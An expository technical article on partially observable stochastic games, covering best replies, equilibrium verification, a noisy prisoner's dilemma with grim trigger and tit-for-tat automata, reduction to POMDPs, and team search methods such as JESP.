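# Computing and Checking Equilibria in Partially Observable Stochastic Games

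## The model: several agents, a hidden state and private signals

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) models several decision makers who act repeatedly in a shared world that none of them sees in full. Each player has its own payoffs and receives its own imperfect signals, and the players' combined actions affect how the world changes. Economists use a special case to study firms that may be cutting prices in secret. Computer scientists apply the general form to teams of robots, shared radio channels and card games, and often call it a partially observable Markov game.

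In game theory, the standard solution for such a model is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. A narrower problem is to fix the strategies of all players but one and look for the remaining player's best reply. An equilibrium consists of best replies, but a single best reply can fall well short of an equilibrium, especially when players see different things and each must guess what the others have seen.

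### The parts of the game

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, set out the model for games of finite length. With a discount factor added for games that never end, it has these parts:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set S of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state;
- for each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions (a joint action a lists one action per player);
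- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- for each player i, a finite set Oᵢ of signals, and a signal rule Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the players jointly receive the signals o = (o₁, …, oₙ);
- for each player i, a payoff Rᵢ(s, a);
- a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the weight on a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now.

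Bernstein and colleagues tried their algorithm on a radio problem in which two nodes share a channel and each can store one message. The state records which messages are waiting. Each period, both nodes decide whether to send without knowing the other's decision. If exactly one sends, the message gets through and both nodes earn 1. If both send, the messages collide and neither node earns anything. The state then changes. After a successful send, one node's store refills with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1, while a blocked message stays in its store. Each node then receives a noisy signal of whether a message got through before the next period begins. Neither node ever sees the other's store or signal.

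The rule Z covers all players' signals jointly because their errors can be correlated. For example, a burst of static may mislead both nodes. Papers differ on timing. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), signals depend on the new state and the latest actions. In *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026), they depend on the state alone and arrive before the players act. A modeller can often convert between these conventions by enlarging the state, but a model written in one convention must be translated before it is used in software written for another.

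### Strategies and best replies

After t periods, player i holds a private history, the record (aᵢ¹, oᵢ¹, …, aᵢᵗ, oᵢᵗ) of its own actions and signals. A strategy σᵢ assigns an action to every possible private history, or a probability distribution over actions if the player randomises. Machine-learning papers call this a policy. A player who never randomises can ignore its own past actions, because its strategy and past signals already determine them. Mailath and Morris (2005) use this simplification in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*.

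The number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of periods. With two actions and two signals, a plan for t periods must specify an action for each of 2ᵗ − 1 signal sequences. That makes 8 plans for two periods, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Bernstein and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid listing them all.

Fix a strategy for every player and write σ for the whole set. Player i's expected payoff is

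Vᵢ(σ) = E[ Σₜ δᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation runs over states, signals and any randomising by the players. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns this total into an average payoff per period. Now write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. A best reply to σ₋ᵢ is a strategy σᵢ for which

Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) for every strategy σᵢ′ open to player i.

The phrase "every strategy" matters. A player may deviate to a rule with unlimited memory even when the strategies under examination are very simple.

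### Nash, approximate and sequential equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy alone. Sang and Maheshwari use this approximate notion, as does *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), whose aim is an algorithm that learns such strategies. Exploitability measures how much the players could gain by switching to best replies, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

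In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy must be optimal as judged from the first period. Play need not be optimal after histories that the strategies rule out, so the equilibrium can rest on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. Sequential equilibrium excludes such threats by pairing the strategies with beliefs, which give, after each private history, a probability distribution over everything the player cannot see. Given those beliefs, each player's continuing play must be optimal after every private history. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies, meaning that they are the limit of what Bayes' rule yields when every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability and those probabilities shrink to zero.

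In many games with private signals the two notions nearly coincide. Suppose the signals have full support, meaning that every combination of signals can follow every joint action. Mailath and Morris rely on the known result that each Nash equilibrium then has a counterpart that produces the same play and is optimal after every history. Since every signal is always possible, a player's strategy rules out only the histories in which that player departed from it. Replacing the player's behaviour after such departures with a best reply does not change anyone else's calculation, because those histories never arise while the player keeps to the strategy.

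By the one-shot deviation principle, a strategy is optimal after every private history if, at each such history, the player cannot gain by taking one different action now and following the strategy from then on. This avoids comparing the strategy with infinitely many alternatives. To see why the principle holds, suppose some deviation is profitable. With discounting, payoffs far enough ahead have almost no weight, so the deviation is still profitable if the player returns to the strategy after finitely many periods. If the last departure from the strategy is profitable by itself, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. Otherwise, the player can drop it without loss and consider the one before, repeating this until a single profitable departure is found.

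Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, extended the one-deviation principle to sequential equilibrium under a weak consistency condition on beliefs. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, use it for repeated games with private signals. They note that the principle removes the need to check infinitely many deviations, but one-step deviations must still be checked at infinitely many private histories, each with its own belief.

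### Special cases

With a single player, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty. The problem is then to find a best strategy rather than an equilibrium, and the player can summarise everything it has seen in a belief about the current state.

When all players have identical payoffs, as in the radio problem, the model is a decentralised POMDP. Garrido-Merchán gives a smaller example with a single period. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of −2, their best plan is for each to follow its own signal, which averages 5.36. With a penalty of −20, the same plan averages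 −0.4, and they do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both versions, so the usefulness of a private signal depends on what the partner does with its own.

A team's best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium, because any player who could gain by changing strategy alone would raise everyone's score. But a Nash equilibrium is not always the best joint plan. Suppose two players each press button 0 or button 1. Both receive 0 if they both press 0, some large K if they both press 1, and a loss if they press different buttons. Pressing 0 together is an equilibrium however large K is, because a player who switches alone causes a loss.

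When two players have opposed payoffs, the game is zero-sum, and one player gains whatever the other loses. *NashDreamer* (2026), a learning method for such games, sets R₁ = −R₂ and assumes that the two players' combined records identify the full history of play, which neither can observe alone. In the general case, payoffs are neither fully shared nor fully opposed. Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard there, so *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* covers only potential games, where one common function tracks every player's gain from changing its own strategy.

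If the state never changes, the players face the same payoffs in every period, and the model is a repeated game. Each player is still uncertain about what the others will do next, because their actions depend on signals that the player cannot see.

### What players see of one another

Economists classify repeated games by how well the players can observe, or monitor, each other's actions. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees every action. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same noisy signal of the actions, such as a market price that depends on how much each firm has produced. Under private monitoring, each player receives its own noisy signal, which the others do not see. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Iwasaki, Joe and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the private case with the managers of two competing stores. Each sets a price and sees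 only how many customers visit her own store. A quiet day may mean that the rival has cut her price, or it may be chance.

Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the complexity of the private case to the lack of common information. When signals are public, the players can base their future behaviour on a shared record, so they always agree on what each will do next. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that under private monitoring a player must instead infer the others' plans from its own signals, and that these inferences soon become complicated.

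Two intermediate cases are common. Monitoring is almost-public when each player receives a private signal but the signals nearly always agree. Mailath and Morris build such games by starting from a public signal and giving each player a private copy that occasionally differs. Monitoring is nearly perfect (or almost perfect) when each private signal nearly always matches the action the other player took. Agreement and accuracy are separate properties, since two managers who read the same misleading newspaper can agree and both be wrong.

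Some formulations build the split between shared and private information into the model. Amii, a machine-intelligence institute in Alberta, has published the factored-observation stochastic game, which divides what players observe into public and private parts. Sang and Maheshwari similarly divide each player's information into common and private parts.

### A noisy prisoner's dilemma

One small game is enough to show most of the difficulties. Iwasaki and colleagues use a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the row player's first:

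| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so in a single round both defect and both get 0. Repeating the game can give them a reason to cooperate. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to each player.

After each round, each player privately receives a signal, g for good or b for bad. The correct signal is g if the other player cooperated and b if the other player defected. Both signals are correct with probability p, and both are wrong with probability s. There is also a probability q that only player 1's signal is wrong, and the same probability that only player 2's is. So p + 2q + s = 1, and each player's signal is wrong with probability q + s.

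The relative sizes of q and s determine how strongly the players' errors are correlated. If p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08, each signal is wrong 9 per cent of the time, but when one player's signal is wrong, the other's is also wrong with probability 0.08/0.09, or about 89 per cent. If the errors were independent and p were still 0.9, each signal would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time and s would be less than 0.003. In that case, a player who suspected an error would have good reason to think that the other had received the correct signal.

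These probabilities describe nearly perfect monitoring. The difference from almost-public monitoring is clearest when one player cooperates and the other defects. If both signals are correct, the cooperator sees b and the defector sees g. Under almost-public monitoring, the two players would nearly always see the same letter, so at least one of them would get a wrong signal.

A player could also learn from its payoff. If players received the payoffs in the table, they could work out the other's action at once and the signals would be pointless. Iwasaki and colleagues therefore make the payoff a player receives depend only on its own action and signal, so it adds no information beyond the signal, and the table gives the average payoffs. With the numbers above, a cooperator can receive about 1.22 after g and −1.22 after b, which averages to 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector.

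A strategy for this game is a rule over endlessly many histories, but a small machine can represent some of the interesting ones. An automaton strategy consists of finitely many internal states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the latest signal. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat each need two, R (reward) and P (punishment):

```
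Grim trigger
  start --> [ R: cooperate ] ----- b -----> [ P: defect ]
            stay on g                       stay on g or b

Tit-for-tat
  start --> [ R: cooperate ] ----- b -----> [ P: defect ]
                             <---- g ------
            stay on g                       stay on b
```

Under grim trigger, one bad signal, true or false, ends the player's cooperation for good. Under tit-for-tat, the player takes the action that the last signal indicated the other had taken, so a good signal restores cooperation. When both players use automata, each player needs to know only the current state of the other's automaton, not the rest of the other's past.

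Researchers make slightly different claims about such a machine. The automata of Phelan and Skrzypacz move on the player's own action as well as its signal, and they cover play on the expected path and after the player's own deviations from it. Those of Iwasaki and colleagues move on signals alone and cover only the expected path. For example, suppose both players use grim trigger and start in R, but player 1 defects anyway and then sees g. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the probability that player 2 has seen b, and so will defect for ever, is p/(p + q), or about 99 per cent. If player 1's automaton moves on signals alone, it is still in R, so following it means cooperating with a player who is almost certainly punishing. A one-shot check made only along the expected path would assume that player 1 does this, and would therefore understate the temptation to deviate. Iwasaki and colleagues avoid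 the problem by comparing the automaton with every possible strategy for the deviating player.

### Computing a best reply, verifying an equilibrium, finding one

Computing a best reply means finding one player's best strategy given the other players' strategies. This is a single-agent problem, and it reduces to a POMDP when the other players use automata. The other players may still gain by changing their own strategies, so the result need not be an equilibrium. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best reply to an opponent who always cooperates is to always defect, but that opponent would then do better by defecting too.

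To verify an equilibrium, a verifier takes a complete set of strategies, one for each player, and checks whether each is a best reply to the rest. In a symmetric game where both players use the same strategy, checking one player is enough. A single profitable deviation by any player shows that the strategies are not an equilibrium, and the verifier need not find out what the players would do instead. For a sequential equilibrium, the verifier must also show that the strategies remain optimal after every private history.

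One way to find an equilibrium given only the game is to list candidate strategies and verify each. With two actions and two signals, there are 64 two-state automata with a given starting state, since each state has two possible actions and each of the four state-signal pairs has two possible successors. Even if none of the 64 is an equilibrium strategy, a larger automaton might be, or a strategy that no finite automaton can represent. Some equilibria are also of little interest. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, both players defecting in every round is an equilibrium for any p, q and s, since a player whose opponent ignores all signals can only lose by cooperating. It is harder to find equilibria in which both players cooperate most of the time, because each will eventually receive a false signal that the other has defected.

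## Computing a best reply to a fixed opponent

When an opponent's strategy is fixed, the player can treat the opponent as part of the environment. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) states that a POSG reduces to a POMDP for one agent when the policies of all the others are fixed. The hidden state of this POMDP has to include everything that affects the player's later payoffs and signals. In most games, that means the state of the world and the internal state of every opponent. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the world never changes, so only the current state of the opponent's automaton is hidden from the player.

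### From an automaton to a POMDP

Let player 2 use an automaton with states θ. In state θ it takes action f(θ), and after receiving signal o₂ it moves to state τ(θ, o₂). Player 1 knows these rules but sees neither θ nor o₂. In the POMDP that Iwasaki and colleagues construct for player 1, the hidden state is θ, the actions and signals are player 1's own, and action a₁ pays R₁(a₁, f(θ)). The last ingredient is the probability that player 1 receives signal o₁ while the automaton moves to θ′:

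Pr(o₁, θ′ | θ, a₁) = Σ Z(o₁, o₂ | a₁, f(θ)),

where the sum runs over the signals o₂ that would send the automaton from θ to θ′. For an opponent who uses grim trigger, the formula gives:

| Player 1 | Opponent now | g, then R | g, then P | b, then R | b, then P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | R | p | q | q | s |
| Defects | R | q | p | s | q |
| Either | P | 0 | q + s | 0 | p + q |

In the second row, where player 1 defects against a cooperator, the most likely outcome is that player 1 sees g and the opponent starts to punish.

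Player 1 holds a belief β, which gives each automaton state a probability β(θ). After taking action a₁ and receiving signal o₁, it applies Bayes' rule:

β′(θ′) = Σ_θ β(θ) Pr(o₁, θ′ | θ, a₁) / Pr(o₁ | β, a₁).

The denominator is the total probability of the signal, which makes the new beliefs sum to one. Against grim trigger a single number is enough, so let β be the probability that the opponent is in R. If player 1 cooperates and sees b, the new belief is

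β′ = βq / [β(q + s) + (1 − β)(p + q)].

Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, a paper that dates from 1998, notes that this belief carries all the information in the history that bears on the best action, so the player needs to keep only β. The value of holding belief β satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(β) = max over a₁ of { Σ_θ β(θ) R₁(a₁, f(θ)) + δ Σ Pr(o₁ | β, a₁) V(β′) },

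where the second sum runs over player 1's signals. The best action balances today's expected payoff against the discounted value of the belief that the action and signal will lead to.

Standard POMDP software expects a signal that depends on the action and the next state, but in a repeated game the signal depends on the current actions, and the two players' errors may be correlated. Iwasaki and colleagues solve the problem by making each hidden state a pair, the automaton's previous state and its current one. Given that a cooperating player's opponent stayed in R, the player saw g with probability p/(p + q). A modeller who multiplies the separate probabilities of the signal and the next state can get badly wrong beliefs. Suppose p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08, and player 1 cooperates while sure that the opponent is in R, then sees b. The correct belief that the opponent is still in R is q/(q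 + s), or 1/9, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.91.

### Why the value function consists of straight lines

A complete plan for the player's remaining periods specifies what it will do after each signal. The plan has expected value v(R) if the opponent is now in R and v(P) if it is in P, so a player with belief β expects βv(R) + (1 − β)v(P), a straight line in β. With finitely many periods left there are finitely many plans, and the value function V is the upper envelope of their lines, meaning the highest line at each belief. V bends only where the best plan changes. With more than two hidden states the lines become planes, and each plan's values form a vector with one entry per hidden state. Hansen credits Smallwood and Sondik (1973) with the proof that each application of the Bellman equation preserves this shape.

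For example, let p = 25/36, q = 5/36 and s = 1/36, so that each player's signal is wrong with probability 1/6 and the errors are independent, and let δ = 0.9. With one period left, defecting against grim trigger is worth 2β and cooperating is worth 2β − 1, so the player defects at every belief. With two periods left, an opponent in R stays there with probability 5/6 if the player cooperates and 1/6 if it defects. Cooperating and then defecting is worth 3.5β − 1, while defecting twice is worth 2.3β, so the player cooperates if β is above 5/6, or about 0.833. This threshold falls to 0.725, 0.689 and 0.665 with three, four and five periods left.

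Value iteration repeats this step, called a backup. If the current value function has m lines, a new plan consists of an action now and one of the m old plans after each signal. With two actions and two signals, that makes 2m² candidate lines, and the solver discards those that are not highest at any belief. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so with δ = 0.9, 44 backups are enough to cut the error to a hundredth. In an infinite game the limit is still convex but need not consist of finitely many lines, though enough lines can approximate it as closely as needed.

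Policy iteration works on the player's own automaton, which the POMDP literature calls a finite-state controller. Each controller state corresponds to one line. To find the lines, the solver computes the value of every pair of controller state and hidden state. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) relies on the fact that the sequence of pairs is a Markov chain, meaning that the next pair depends only on the current one. The values therefore solve a system of linear equations. In Hansen's version, the solver then performs one backup and compares the new lines with the old. Duplicate lines change nothing. If a new line lies above an old one at every belief, its plan replaces the old line's controller state. Any other new line becomes an additional state. The solver then evaluates the improved controller and repeats until a backup produces only duplicates, at which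 point the controller is optimal.

Hansen compared the two methods on nine small test problems, and policy iteration was consistently faster. On one of them, value iteration took 512 seconds to come within 0.01 of the optimum and policy iteration took 12. Some problems had small optimal controllers, while on others the method generated hundreds of controller states without reaching an exact optimum. Hansen concluded that a problem's difficulty depends mainly on how large a controller it needs for good performance. Computers in 1998 could not complete a single backup in reasonable time on problems with more than about ten or fifteen states, actions or signals.

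### The best reply to grim trigger

Qiu (2015), in *The Complexity of Verifying Finite State Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, uses the same signal probabilities to ask whether grim trigger is a best reply to itself. Suppose first that both players follow it. Write V_RP for player 1's value when it is in R and player 2 is in P, and likewise for the other pairs. Then:

- V_PP = 0, since both players defect for good.
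- V_RP = −1 + 0.9 × (1/6) × V_RP. Player 1 loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, and goes on doing so only if it receives the wrong signal.
- V_PR = 2 + 0.9 × (1/6) × V_PR. Player 1 gains 2, and can gain it again only if player 2 receives the wrong signal.
- V_RR = 1 + 0.9 × [(25/36)V_RR + (5/36)V_RP + (5/36)V_PR + (1/36)V_PP].

The solutions are V_RP = −20/17 ≈ −1.1765, V_PR = 40/17 ≈ 2.3529 and V_RR = 52/17 ≈ 3.0588. A player with belief β therefore expects 3.0588β − 1.1765(1 − β) from grim trigger started in R, and 2.3529β from defecting forever. The two are equal when 72β − 20 = 40β, which gives β = 0.625.

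Now suppose player 1 is certain at the start that player 2 is in R. Grim trigger tells it to cooperate and then punish if it sees b. But player 2 certainly cooperated, so a bad signal in the first round must be false. Since the players' errors are independent, it also reveals nothing about what player 2 saw. Player 2 has begun to punish only if its own signal was wrong, which happens with probability 1/6. Player 1's belief is therefore 5/6 after either signal, well above 0.625, and it should carry on cooperating. If it ignores the first signal and follows grim trigger from the second round, it expects

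1 + 0.9 × [(5/6)(52/17) + (1/6)(−20/17)] = 53/17 ≈ 3.1176,

compared with 3.0588 from grim trigger. So grim trigger is not a best reply to itself when the players start out certain of each other.

One round of policy iteration confirms that nothing does better. Starting from grim trigger's two lines, a backup produces 2 × 2² = 8 candidates, and three are highest somewhere:

| Plan | Value if opponent is in R | Value if opponent is in P | Best for beliefs |
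|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for good | 2.3529 | 0 | 0 to 0.625 |
| Grim trigger, starting in R | 3.0588 | −1.1765 | 0.625 to 0.9375 |
| Cooperate, ignore the signal, then grim trigger | 3.1176 | −2.0588 | 0.9375 to 1 |

(Qiu's thesis misprints the slope of the line for one losing candidate, cooperating once and then defecting for good, as 3.3647. The correct slope is 3.7647.) A second backup changes nothing, because no action and signal can leave the player with a belief above 5/6, and the third plan is best only above 0.9375. The three plans therefore give the exact value function of the infinite game, and the best reply for a player who starts out certain of the opponent's state is an automaton with three states.

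The gain of 1/17, about 0.06, is small and easy to miss. No two-state automaton can achieve it, because the player has to respond differently to a bad signal in the first round than to one in the second. Grim trigger is the best two-state reply to grim trigger from a certain start, so a test limited to two-state deviations would wrongly accept it as an equilibrium.

Grim trigger becomes a best reply to itself if the players start with some doubt about each other's state. A player who starts in R must believe with probability between 0.625 and 0.9375 that the other is also in R. If it then cooperates and sees g, its belief lies between 0.744 and 0.823, and cooperating again is optimal. If it sees b, its belief is at most 0.625, and switching to punishment is optimal. Once it defects, its belief stays below 0.17, so it has no reason to return to cooperation. A player who starts in P needs an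 initial belief of at most 0.625. If both players' initial beliefs meet these conditions, the strategies are in equilibrium. Economic theorists sometimes randomise the players' starting states to produce such beliefs. Iwasaki and colleagues use the same reduction to test automata by computer. Their program solves the POMDP once and checks whether its best value at the starting belief equals what the player gets by following the automaton.

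When signal errors are correlated, grim trigger can be a best reply to itself even if each player starts out certain that the other will cooperate. With p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08, the same equations give V_RR = 5.31 and a crossing point of about 0.257. If a player who was certain of cooperation sees b, its belief that the opponent will keep cooperating falls to 1/9, because when its own signal is wrong the opponent's usually is too. This is below the crossing point, so punishing is better. The player knows that its bad signal was false, but it punishes because the opponent has probably seen one as well and is about to defect.

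### Opponents with long memories

When players can see each other's actions, a player can compute a best reply even to opponents with long memories. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that if every opponent bases its actions on the current state and the last K periods, some best reply also depends only on these. The player can treat the last K periods as part of a fully visible state and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated games.

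This shortcut fails with private signals because the player cannot see the record its opponent acts on. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that responds to its last K signals can be in any of 2ᴷ states, and the player's belief must assign a probability to each. For K = 20, that is over a million probabilities. The player's best reply may also need far more memory than the opponent has, and in some POMDPs no finite controller is optimal.

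A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a continuous quantity that it updates after each observation (*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, 2020), so an opponent of this kind has no finite list of memory states. Computing a best reply still reduces to a POMDP in principle, but solvers built for a short list of hidden states no longer apply. If the game and the opponent's policy are known, one option is to compress the history. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) does this by constructing a finite-state machine whose states approximately predict future payoffs, with a guarantee on the approximation.

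The more common option is to train a second network against the first. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, the researchers trained a separate agent for each position at the table, against two copies of Solly whose policy was fixed. The trained agent's winnings are a lower bound on what a best reply would win, because the agent is only one of the available strategies. A better reply may therefore exist even if the agent gains nothing by deviating.

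*NashDreamer* reduces the risk by training ten such agents from different random starts and reporting the best result. It also gives a way to detect some undertrained agents. A player can always copy the strategy under test, so a best reply must earn at least what that strategy earns against itself, and a trained agent that earns less was trained too briefly. Passing this check does not prove that the training was long enough. In the grim-trigger example, a learner that only found grim trigger again would earn 3.0588 and pass, although 3.1176 was available. Where a game is small enough, an exact calculation avoids the uncertainty. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs.

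### Unknown opponents and learning opponents

A player who does not know the opponent's strategy, but knows the possible strategies and their probabilities, can add the opponent's type to the hidden state. Suppose the opponent uses grim trigger with probability 0.8 and always defects otherwise. A constant defector behaves exactly like a grim-trigger player in P, so this is the earlier problem with an initial belief of 0.8, and the best reply is grim trigger. A 20 per cent chance of meeting a defector is enough to make defecting after a bad first signal optimal.

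Uncertainty about types makes the problem hard even when all actions are visible. Zhu and Lin show that a best reply to an opponent drawn from several limited-memory types may need unlimited memory, since any part of the past can be evidence about the type. The player cannot average the types into one opponent who randomises afresh each period, because the opponent's type is fixed at the start and its early actions therefore help to predict its later ones. Zhu and Lin reduce the problem to an infinite-horizon POMDP, and no algorithm can find an exact optimum for every such POMDP.

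Playing the best reply to the most likely type can do worse than another policy, because it ignores how much the player loses if the opponent is a different type. At belief 0.6, the grim-trigger opponent is more likely to be cooperating (state R) than punishing. The best reply to an opponent who is certainly in R is the three-state automaton, which is worth 1.05 at that belief, while defecting forever is worth 1.41.

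Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, tested the shortcut in a pursuit game on a 25 × 25 grid, where two pursuers try to catch one evader among obstacles that block their view. They built the opponents by level-k reasoning, in which level 0 follows a preset rule and each higher level learns a reply to the level below. They had nine evaders and nine pursuer strategies, each trained against one of the evaders. One type of controller estimated the evader's level at every step and used the matching pursuer strategy. Another learned from the game's rewards which strategy to use, without having to identify the evader. Its return was 11.2 per cent higher than that of the best controller of the first type.

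More accurate guesses of the evader's level could not close the gap. In another test, the researchers had a guessing controller play first, then revealed the evader's true level so that the pursuers could switch to the matching strategy. The pursuers did worse the later they switched, and after a long enough delay they did worse than the reward-trained controller, which never learned the level. A strategy trained from the start of a game may have had no practice in the positions that other strategies lead to. Even an exact best reply from the start need not be optimal there. For example, a player who has just defected against a grim-trigger opponent that was certainly in R now has a belief of 1/6. The player has identified the opponent correctly, but starting the three-state automaton at that point is worth −1.20, while continuing to defect is worth 0.39. An exact value function avoids this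 problem because it gives the best plan for every belief.

If the opponent's true strategy is not among the types considered, the reply carries no guarantee. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on exploiting opponents in games such as poker, warns that a best reply built on a wrong model can itself be highly exploitable. The three-state reply to grim trigger loses 2.06 on average against an opponent who always defects, while defecting from the start would lose nothing.

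An opponent that learns during play is formally still playing a fixed strategy. Zhu and Lin treat a learning rule as a strategy with unlimited memory, because it maps the whole history to an action. The player could in principle compute a best reply to the learning rule, but the hidden state would have to include everything the opponent has learned. Some computable strategies have no computable best reply, even in a repeated game with visible actions.

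Many methods compute a reply to the opponent's current behaviour, and the reply goes out of date when that behaviour changes. Suppose player 1 adopts the three-state strategy that is the exact best reply to grim trigger, and player 2 then learns how player 1 plays. Since player 1 ignores its first signal, player 2 can defect in the first round without punishment. By doing so and then playing its best reply, player 2 raises its payoff from 3.65 to 4.81, so it no longer has a reason to use grim trigger.

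## How algorithms use best replies to search for equilibria

When an opponent keeps changing its strategy, a learner has no fixed strategy to reply to. Most algorithms that search for equilibria avoid this by holding every player's strategy fixed except one, computing or learning that player's best reply, and then moving on to the next player. If each strategy is a best reply to the others, nothing changes and the search stops at a Nash equilibrium. Some searches never stop, and others stop at an equilibrium that is bad for every player.

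### Why the opponents stay fixed

Reinforcement learning estimates an action's value by averaging over many plays, and the average is useful only if all the plays come from the same problem. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has an average payoff of 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector. If the opponent drifts from cooperating to defecting, the learner's average falls between these values and is wrong for both strategies. Holding the opponent's strategy fixed also fixes the probabilities of payoffs and signals, so the learner again faces a POMDP. Garrido-Merchán points out that this reduction fails when all the agents are learning.

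An experiment in *NashDreamer* shows that a model can fail to learn a game's payoffs when the opponent's strategy keeps changing. The game was rock-paper-scissors with payoffs doubled whenever either player chose paper. A model trained on both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. A second model was trained on only one player's actions. Because the payoff to rock depends on what the opponent is currently playing, this model could not separate the rules of the game from the opponent's strategy, and its final error was larger than an untrained model's.

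A reply to a fixed opponent is specialised to that opponent. In the pursuit game that Kalanther and colleagues studied, each pursuer strategy won more often against the evader it had trained on than the other pursuer strategies did, by 32 per cent on average.

### Replies that cycle and replies that settle badly

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose both start with heads. Player 2's best reply is tails, player 1's best reply to that is tails, player 2 then switches to heads, and so does player 1. This cycle of four replies repeats forever. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability. Heads and tails are then both best replies, so an algorithm that returns a single action will move away from the equilibrium.

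In other games the replies converge, but to a poor outcome. For example, suppose both players start with tit-for-tat in the noisy prisoner's dilemma with independent errors, where each signal is wrong with probability 1/6 and the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating now raises the probability that the opponent cooperates next round from 1/6 to 5/6. This adds 0.9 × 2/3 × 2 = 1.2 to the player's expected discounted payoff, more than the 1 it loses by cooperating, whatever signals it has seen. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to always cooperate, which earns 7, compared with 6.25 for replying with tit-for-tat. But the best reply to always cooperating is to always defect, which is also the best reply to itself. After two rounds of replies, the players have gone from earning 6.25 each to an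 equilibrium in which each earns 0.

The search may miss better equilibria. If errors are strongly correlated (p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08), the replies follow the same path from tit-for-tat to constant defection, but grim trigger played by both players is also an equilibrium, worth 5.31 to each. Players who started with grim trigger would have stayed there.

### Alternating replies in a team

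Cycles cannot occur if all players share the same payoff, because each improvement for one player raises everyone's score. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) uses this fact in JESP (joint equilibrium-based search for policies). JESP starts with a random plan for each team member. It finds the best plan for one member while the others' plans stay fixed, then does the same for the next, and stops when a full round brings no improvement. The search must end because the number of plans is finite and every round before the last raises the score. At that point, no member can raise the score alone.

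In the best-reply step, the hidden state includes the state of the world and everything the partners have observed, because their actions depend on those observations. The first version of JESP tried every possible plan for the member whose turn it was, which took 318 seconds on a three-period problem. A version based on dynamic programming solved the same problem in too little time to measure, and a seven-period problem in 30 seconds.

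The test problem had two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. In each period, each of two agents could open a door or listen. If both listened, each heard the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. In one version of the payoffs, listening together scored −2, and opening the right-hand door together scored 20 if the treasure was there and 0 if the tiger was. The best two-period plan was to open that door together twice, which averaged 20. JESP ended at −4 from some starting plans, the score for listening together in both periods.

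The search got stuck because listening is a best reply to listening, so both agents must change together to do better. If the partner only ever listens, an agent who opens a door receives 9 or loses 101. Even after hearing one signal, opening the more promising door is worth 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5, while listening again is worth −2. Restarting from several random plans found the better solution. Restarts took little compute, since on a three-period version JESP evaluated about 7,000 plans where an exhaustive search evaluated 4 million.

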